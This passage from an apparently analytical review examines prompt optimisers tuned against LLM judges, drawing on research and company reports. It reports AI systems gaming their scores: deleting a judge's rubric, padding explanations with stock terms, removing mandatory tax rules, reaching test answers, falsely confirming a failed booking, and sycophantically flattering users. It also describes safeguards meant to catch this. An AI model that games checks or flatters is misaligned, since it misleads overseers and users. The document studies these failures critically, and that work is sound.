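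Kleinkop and colleagues tested whether a tuned judge stays accurate. Their judges graded a stream of 500 conversation turns and received new prompts at intervals, based on the human ratings so far. The 0.53 in the table comes from a method that rewrites only the rubric, with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge. The 0.74 is calculated from the reported 28% improvement over the untuned judge. After 214 turns, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low human ratings. The tuned judge's error went from 58% lower than the untuned judge's just before the change to 12% higher just after it, then to 25% lower after two more prompt revisions.

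Prompt optimisation changes the mix of good and bad replies, so a judge tuned on the old replies may do worse than an untuned one. Revising the judge as soon as its recent errors passed a threshold gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 for revising it on a fixed schedule. But this relied on an accurate human rating immediately after every turn, which Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

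In RubricForge, the tuned judge got three more of the 62 test conversations right than the generic judge did, a difference that was not statistically significant. All three were failures that the generic judge had passed. In one, the booking system returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The generic judge passed 9 of the 52 failed conversations and the tuned judge passed 6, which is a third fewer, though the paper calls the reduction "roughly half".

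Quinn and colleagues argue that passing a failure is the more dangerous mistake, since it can put a broken agent into service. The tuned judge would still be a poor target for an optimiser. It passed only 2 of the 10 successful conversations, along with 6 failures. A judge that failed every conversation would have been right 84% of the time. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might do much better with the same rubric.

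All three experiments measure only the judge's accuracy. They do not show what happens when an optimiser tunes a task prompt against the improved judge, although companies such as the digital bank Nubank already use tuned judges.

### Objections to preference feedback

Most teams have only a few raters. Choosing informative pairs, as APOHF does, reduces the number of comparisons a search needs, and a judge tuned on a few hundred labels can score any number of outputs. Teams still need to confirm the final result. If 60% of users prefer the new prompt's replies, a test needs about 190 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. At 55%, it needs about 780. A company with heavy traffic can collect that many in a day, but a team with three annotators will struggle to.

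Pooled comparisons can hide disagreement between groups, just as average ratings can. Suppose 60% of customers want detailed replies and 40% want short ones, and each customer picks the kind they want 90% of the time. Detailed replies then win 58% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score difference of 0.32, the same as if every customer chose the detailed reply 58% of the time. Lin and colleagues treat variability in human decisions as noise, which is reasonable for APOHF because one user makes all the choices. When an optimiser pools choices from many users, the same assumption makes strong disagreement between them look like a weak shared preference.

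PDO's win counts can also hide disagreement between users. If a third of users rank three prompts A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so all three prompts get the same Copeland score. The remedy for both methods is to record who made each choice and look for groups with similar preferences, then write a prompt for each group or decide openly whose preference counts. That takes more data from each person, and it only works if the system can tell which group a new user belongs to.

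People may also reward what pleases them at first sight. The airline customer whose booking had failed would probably have preferred the agent's cheerful confirmation to an honest report of the error, at least until they discovered the failure at the airport. In Lin and colleagues' third experiment, a reward model scored the first answer to "What is there to do in Atlantic City?" at 82 and the final one at 180. Lin and colleagues say the final answer, a numbered list, "aligns well with human preferences". Readers may well like the list, but a visitor who had followed its advice would be a better judge of it.

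One reply is to ask people later, once they know how things turned out, or to check the outcome directly as Quinn and colleagues did. Another is to keep mandatory rules out of the vote. Acharya and colleagues tested this on a sentiment classifier whose prompt told it to pass any text containing "film" or "movie" to a human reviewer. The target metric counted every referral as a wrong answer, as an impatient customer might. Letting the optimiser edit the rule, rather than locking it, raised the target score by about 10 points but lowered a score that gave credit for following the rule by about 17 points. Telling the optimiser not to edit the rule didn't protect it.

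Locking a rule's text in the prompt only partly preserved its effect. The classifier followed the locked rule 96.5% of the time before optimisation and 66.8% afterwards, because edits elsewhere in the prompt changed the classifier's behaviour. A mandatory rule therefore needs its own behavioural test, whatever users or judges prefer.

The optimiser can still exploit any errors in a tuned judge that the human labels didn't correct, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that PDO may favour a style the judge is biased towards. Align-Pro's penalty slows this exploitation. Grading the result with a different family of models, as Wu and colleagues did, exposes errors peculiar to one judge but not those that all the models share, such as a bias towards longer outputs. Collecting new human labels on the optimised outputs addresses the problem more directly, but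 it has to be repeated after every major change.

A team can also use a separate evaluation, rather than the judge's grades, to decide whether to deploy a prompt. The recommender project in *Textual User Taste* used MIPROv2 to find a prompt a third as long as the best hand-written one, with an average grade of 80.2%. It then based the deployment decision on a separate evaluation of how useful the resulting user profiles were downstream. This works as long as nobody tunes prompts to the second evaluation as well.

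### Asking people about the results

The most direct test is to show people outputs from the original and optimised prompts and ask which they prefer. Two studies clearly did this, both with images. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) trained a model to rewrite prompts for higher automatic scores on beauty and relevance. Because those scores might not match human taste, it also had three annotators rank the images, and they generally preferred those from the optimised prompts. In *VisualPrompter* (2025), ten annotators judged 50 samples each and generally preferred the optimised prompts' images for both accuracy and appearance, although the advantage in appearance was slight with the stronger of two image generators.

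In both cases the proxy matched the direction of people's preferences. Thirteen annotators can't show how far this extends to other users, and an image is easier to judge at a glance than a reply that gives advice.

Studies of text come close to this test but don't quite run it. *PromptTailor* (2025) describes a system that writes prompts to match a user's intent. Its stated limitations include having only ten participants in its human assessments and using an LLM judge that counts a marginally better response as an outright win. In *Promptimizer* (2025), 16 social-media users built content filters with an automatic optimiser and with a tool that left them in control, so the experiment compared two ways of writing prompts. For *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024), researchers graded outputs from 30 novices' own prompts and from rewrites by Prompt Maker, a popular tool. But Prompt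 Maker rephrases prompts by fixed rules without looking at any outputs, so no score guided its changes.

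## Reports from deployed systems

Several companies use prompt optimisers on working products, and two reports from 2026 differ on whether higher scores meant better results. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes optimisers that raised their scores without improving the work, and sometimes by making it worse. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues found that Nubank's customers were more satisfied with the versions of a support agent that LLM judges had rated higher.

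### Failures in contract and code review

Wahi ran optimisation loops for several months on ten sets of test cases. Two cover commercial contracts, seven cover compliance policies and one covers source code quality. In the compliance sets, the task model decides whether a clause breaks a policy, quotes the offending text and explains its decision. Contract reviewers had already done the same for each clause, and an LLM judge checked whether the model's explanation matched the reviewer's.

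The judge relied too heavily on standard terms, and once failed a correct explanation because it lacked a stock phrase. In one run, the optimiser rewrote the task model's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of standard terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model got no better at finding faulty clauses.

Some of the explanations may have been correct all along. If so, the first figure, 23.1%, was too low, and the preamble partly made up for the judge's mistake. The preamble would still be of no use to a lawyer reading the explanations. Wahi gives no figures for how well the model found faulty clauses, and the two percentages don't seem to cover the same cases. No compliance set has more than 19 cases, so 23.1% within one set can only be 3 out of 13, and no number of passes out of 13 gives 80.0%.

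In an early prototype, an optimiser improved a judge's score by destroying the judge's prompt:

1. The judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and the optimiser tried to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. With the starting prompt, the ratings were off by 0.96 points on average.
2. The proposer model replaced the whole grading rubric with a placeholder.
3. With nothing to grade against, the judge wrote loose prose that the scoring software couldn't read.
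4. The software caught the errors and recorded a default rating of 3 for every quality.
5. The average error fell to 0.92, so the optimiser chose the gutted prompt.

A constant rating can beat a real judge on this metric. Suppose experts rate four codebases 2, 2, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4, 4 and 5. The judge picks out the best codebase but is off by 1.5 points on average. Rating every codebase 3 doesn't distinguish good ones from bad ones, but it is off by only 0.75 points on average.

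Dropbox treated unreadable outputs the opposite way. Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, counted every unreadable rating of a search result as completely wrong. With the original prompt, a small model produced 358 unreadable outputs out of 856. MIPROv2 cut that to 9, and the judge's error fell from 46.9 to 17.3 on a 0-to-100 scale. Under this rule, the placeholder rubric would have received the worst possible score.

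The most harmful of Wahi's incidents began with a labelling error. A program that turned the reviewers' decisions into labels looked for a particular string in each record. If the string was missing, it labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer had written that it wasn't. One agreement was labelled compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The task model correctly reported the omission, and the metric counted this as a false alarm. To remove the false alarm, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

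Wrong training answers did no clear harm in Melcer and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the prompts picked up mostly general advice. A compliance prompt consists largely of specific rules, so a single wrong label can lead an optimiser to delete a correct rule. Held-out cases offer little protection if they were labelled by the same program as the training cases.

In early runs, some agents gained access to the test answers and scored 100% on six sets where clean runs scored between 35% and 89%.

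### Six rounds of judge tuning

The code-quality judge was too generous. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released memory and would eventually crash, while the human expert gave it 1. It also praised a library's error handling as defensive when the code was silently discarding every error. Wahi reports six rounds of trying to bring its ratings into line with the reference ratings for 54 code directories:

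| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (starting prompt) | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
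| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Wahi's explanation for the last round is that when a judge writes its score first, it then makes up reasons to justify it. The paper concludes that constraining a judge's output works better than giving it more instructions about what to value.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Round 6 matched five more directories than round 5 and three more than the starting prompt. If the new order made no difference and five results changed by chance, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of all five changing in the same direction. In the *LitBench* experiments, training a judge to write its reasoning first lowered its accuracy. Putting the reasons first is easy to try, but it may not help every judge.

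The prompt that matched the ratings for 51.9% of the 54 directories had matched 80% of the 15 used to tune it. If those 15 are among the 54, it matched 12 of them and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting probably explains much of the drop, but the source of the ratings may explain some of it. Senior engineers rated only 15 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them rated the rest. The 15 tuning directories appear to be the ones the engineers rated, since the counts match. If so, the judge was also compared with a different rater on the new directories. However, another passage says the tuning set had 10 directories.

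### The safeguards and their 13 rejections

Wahi responded by letting fixed rules overrule the LLM judge. In the resulting system, PROCTOR, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts edits to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the drafts. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies the edits. The system has five layers of protection:

- Isolation keeps test runs away from anything except their input.
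- Separate roles prevent the models that draft and review edits from running tests or changing the prompt themselves.
- Mechanical checks reject an edit that changes more than two instructions (five for a major restructuring), adds more than one example, tells the task model to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format. The Teacher can't override them.
- Held-out cases stay hidden from the models that write and review edits, and the coordinator records only the overall pass rate.
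- Canary cases are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score triggers an audit.

After applying an edit, the coordinator reruns the training cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate has fallen.

Over about 50 rounds of editing, the system logged 13 rejections. Six were edits that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three edits told the task model to read files or run commands, and two added too many examples. The remaining two entries are the placeholder rubric and a run that passed a canary case.

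Wahi counts each rejection as a bad change prevented, which is too generous. The paper reports that the automatic selection approved the placeholder rubric and only a human audit caught it. Two edits had too many examples because the drafting model's instructions allowed three, while the check allowed one.

A larger problem is that six of the 13 rejections relied on the pass rate, which can itself be wrong. Deleting the tax rules raised agreement with the faulty labels, so a pass-rate check would have accepted the deletion. The mechanical checks protect against several kinds of accident, but they don't compare labels with the reviewers' comments or detect padding in explanations. The Teacher, itself an LLM judge, has to catch the rest.

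PROCTOR holds out no cases from sets with fewer than 20, so none of the seven compliance sets has held-out cases. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and 10.5 on 19 held-out cases, without triggering any safeguards. Wahi considers this the study's best evidence that an improvement carried over to new cases, though the held-out gain was two cases.

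All of this comes from one author, who used a single family of models on private data, with 9 to 100 cases in each set and one run per measurement. The paper catalogues failures and leaves the system's successes to a companion paper, so it can't show how often optimisation goes wrong. The incidents don't depend on large samples, however, because tracing one wrong label to the deletion of a correct rule is enough to show that this can happen.

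### Satisfied customers at Nubank

Gupta and colleagues studied an agent that answers customers who want to know where their new bank card is. They built five judges, each of which answers a yes-or-no question about a conversation, such as whether the agent collected a complete delivery address. Three specialists from the bank's operations team labelled each conversation and explained their decisions, and the majority label counted as correct. GEPA then used the labels and explanations to rewrite the judges' prompts. The paper gives held-out accuracy for four of the judges:

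| What the judge checks | Labelled conversations | Always choosing the commoner label | Starting prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to reissue a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Collection of the address | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The tuned address prompt grew from about 12 lines to 80. Under one new rule, the agent needn't ask for an address if the customer confirms the one on file. Rewriting the judges' instructions clearly helped here, unlike in Wahi's middle rounds, perhaps because GEPA had specialists' explanations to learn from and the questions were narrower.

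The gain for the address judge is uncertain because its test set has only about 27 conversations. The tuned judge got 24 right, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71% to 98%. The paper reports a margin of error of zero, but that covers only repeated runs on the same conversations. The paper gives no accuracy for the fifth judge, which checks whether the agent fully resolved the request and is probably the closest of the five to what customers care about.

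Tuning also made different models agree more when they used the same judge prompt. Gupta and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On card reissues, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini rose from 0 to 0.745, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950. These figures measure agreement between models, which can share the same mistakes, rather than agreement with people. The initial kappa of 0 is also puzzling. It was 0 because GPT-4.1 mini gave every conversation the same label, but such a judge would be right about half the time, not the 77.8% in the table.

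The bank then tested ten new versions of the agent on real customers against the original, V0. It measured satisfaction with a transactional net promoter score, which is the share of enthusiastic customers minus the share of unhappy ones in a survey right after the conversation. Versions with lower failure rates on the judges generally had higher satisfaction. V8 and V10 cut the average failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points, and satisfaction rose by 37 points. V6 barely improved on either measure. The share of customers who solved their problem without a human agent also rose by 29 points, so the higher satisfaction didn't come simply from passing difficult customers to staff.

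This is good evidence that the judges' scores and customers' opinions moved together, but it isn't a test of prompt optimisation. GEPA tuned only the judges. People wrote the agent's prompts, so no program was searching for wording that would raise the judges' scores.

The versions also differed in what the agent could do. V0 could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a person, while later versions could track a delivery and order a replacement card. Getting a replacement card would please a customer and lower the failure rate on card reissues. The two measures could therefore improve together even if the judges were poor at choosing the better of two prompts when the agent's tools stayed the same.

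A comparison between versions built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 comes closer to that choice. The GPT-5 version did better with customers and on every judge except the one for conciseness, where it scored lower because its replies were longer. An optimiser that scored only conciseness would have selected the version customers liked less. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the team also had to add an instruction telling GPT-5 to look up customer data before replying.

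Gupta and colleagues used the judges' scores to drop unpromising versions. This screening wouldn't create a correlation among the remaining versions, and would more likely weaken one. But if the judges rejected a version that customers would have liked, nobody would have found out. The paper calls the correlation strong without giving a coefficient, and there were only ten new versions.

Results from the bank's other agents suggest that the judges predict the direction of a change better than its size. For a debt-management agent, the failure rate fell by only 3.5 points but satisfaction rose by 40. For a credit-limit agent, failures to use the customer's account details fell by 15 points and failures of empathy by 11, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. Both agents improved, as the judges' scores had indicated, though the comparison between them is rough because they have different judges.

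Nubank's staff were reporting on their own product, and surveys are an imperfect standard. Gupta and Braithwaite write on the company's blog that response rates to ordinary promoter surveys are notoriously low. In *Simulation-Maxxing* (2026), a talk published by AI Engineer, Gupta described customer feedback as sparse and noisy. Customers who answer may differ from those who don't, and someone who rates a conversation straight afterwards doesn't yet know whether, for example, a replacement card will arrive.

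### Optimisers that tuned the agent itself

Dropbox used GEPA and MIPROv2 in a sequence that Nubank's paper doesn't describe. It first tuned its judges to match human labels, then used GEPA to tune a chat agent's prompt against those judges. After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26% and answers that missed a key part of the request fell by 13%. Answers were also 9.8% shorter on average, so the gains didn't come from exploiting a judge's preference for longer answers. But the quality figures come from Dropbox's own evaluations, and the company reports no user ratings.

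In *Build, Judge, Optimize*, Herrera, Sheth and colleagues (2026) describe tuning DoorDash's grocery-shopping assistant. They used GEPA to raise a judge's agreement with human reviewers from 84.1% to 91.4%. On 238 held-out conversations with partly simulated customers, the assistant's pass rate was 77.1% when its parts were tuned separately and 84.7% when they were tuned together. The tuned judge graded both versions, so any flaw it still had could have affected both the prompts and the measured pass rates.

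*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that uses real users' behaviour to tune the prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. In each cycle, the optimiser analyses thousands of recent conversations and drafts up to three new prompts. Clinical experts review the drafts before they are used with any users, and a test of about 48 hours then compares them with the current prompt. The target metric is the share of users who return the next day. A prompt that does worse on separate tests for safety or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) can't be selected, however many users return.

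Multiplying the measured gains over eight cycles gives a 29.4% improvement in next-day return. Zhu and colleagues corrected for the winner's curse, which reduced the figure to 13.2%, so more than half the apparent gain was probably luck. Only two of the eight cycles produced a convincing result on their own, although the corrected total is clearly above zero.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that return is a proxy for whether users felt better, and defend it with earlier research in which Ash's more engaged users also had greater improvements in depression symptoms. But people who are improving may be more willing to keep using the app. A chatbot could also bring people back by making them dependent on it, which is one reason the separate safety and sycophancy tests matter.

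### User ratings that misled OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Part of the score used to train the update came directly from users, though OpenAI was changing the model's weights rather than optimising a prompt.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Tests before release generally looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but no release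 test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

The trial with users should have been an independent check, but it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, which are much the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If people tend to approve of agreeable replies at first sight, both the trial and the reward will favour a sycophantic model. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

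OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. OpenAI first edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce much of the harm, then restored the old model. If prompt wording can make a model less sycophantic, an optimiser that scores prompts by thumbs-up ratings might find wording that makes it more sycophantic. GEPA found such wording in Biddulph and Carroll's experiment, where the researchers had built in a reward for agreeing with trusting users.

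OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when trials with users look good.

### What could explain the different outcomes

The cases differ in what the score controlled and in whether anyone had separate evidence from users:

| System | What changed | Main signal for choosing changes | Separate evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
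| Wahi's review tools | Prompts written by an optimiser | Reference labels and LLM judges | None |
| Nubank's card agent | Prompts and tools designed by staff | Tuned LLM judges | Surveys and self-service rate |
| Dropbox's chat agent | Prompt written by an optimiser | Tuned LLM judges | None reported |
| DoorDash's grocery assistant | Prompts written by an optimiser | Tuned LLM judge | None reported |
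| Ash | Prompt written by an optimiser | Next-day return | No measure of symptoms |
| GPT-4o | Model weights | Several rewards, including user ratings | Trial that used similar ratings |

Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so any explanation is partly a matter of judgement. The most likely explanation is how directly the optimisation targeted the score. Wahi's optimisers drafted edits in response to judged failures and kept those that raised the pass rate, so a flaw in the judge or the labels could shape the prompt. Nubank's staff also responded to judged failures, but they understood what the agent was for and were unlikely to fill its replies with terms just because the judge scored them highly.

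Nubank's agent also had more room for real improvement than Wahi's model. V0 couldn't replace a card, so the easiest way to raise the score was to fix a problem that mattered to customers. The judge's mistakes suggest that Wahi's model already explained many clauses adequately, and copying the preferred vocabulary was easier than reasoning better. An agent with the right tools and a well-tested prompt may reach the same point, where some of the remaining failures are due to the judge.

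Label quality also mattered. Three specialists labelled each of Nubank's conversations and wrote explanations, which gave the optimiser a reason for each label. In Wahi's tax case, the reviewer's comment contradicted the label, and the optimiser evidently followed the label. Narrow questions may also be harder to game. If a judge checks for a postcode, the agent can pass only by getting one, but a judge that grades explanations may respond to vocabulary. Criteria drift can still make careful labels out of date.

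Agreement with good human labels doesn't establish that users benefit. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes such agreement as necessary but not sufficient, and reports a five-week trial with tens of millions of members of a streaming service. Members who saw explanations that met the judge's standard watched 0.2% more unfamiliar titles than members who saw no explanations, and 0.3% more of their sessions ended with them finding something to watch. The trial shows that the explanations helped slightly, but not that higher-scoring explanations help more than lower-scoring ones.

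Evidence from users is most useful when it can contradict the score. Nubank's surveys could have shown that customers disliked a version the judges preferred. OpenAI's trial was less able to reveal such a conflict because it measured the same kind of quick reaction as the reward. The testers who did notice a problem had no score to support their concern.

The accounts also differ partly because their writers had different aims. Wahi was collecting failures, while Gupta and colleagues were presenting a method that their employer uses. Wahi's loops may have improved many prompts without problems, and Nubank may have had failures that didn't fit into a conference paper.

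Nubank is well placed to test the main explanation. It could have GEPA tune the card agent's prompt against the existing judges, keep the tools and model fixed, and release several of the resulting prompts regardless of their scores. If satisfaction still rose as the failure rates fell, that would show the judges work as a target for an optimiser as well as a guide for people writing prompts.
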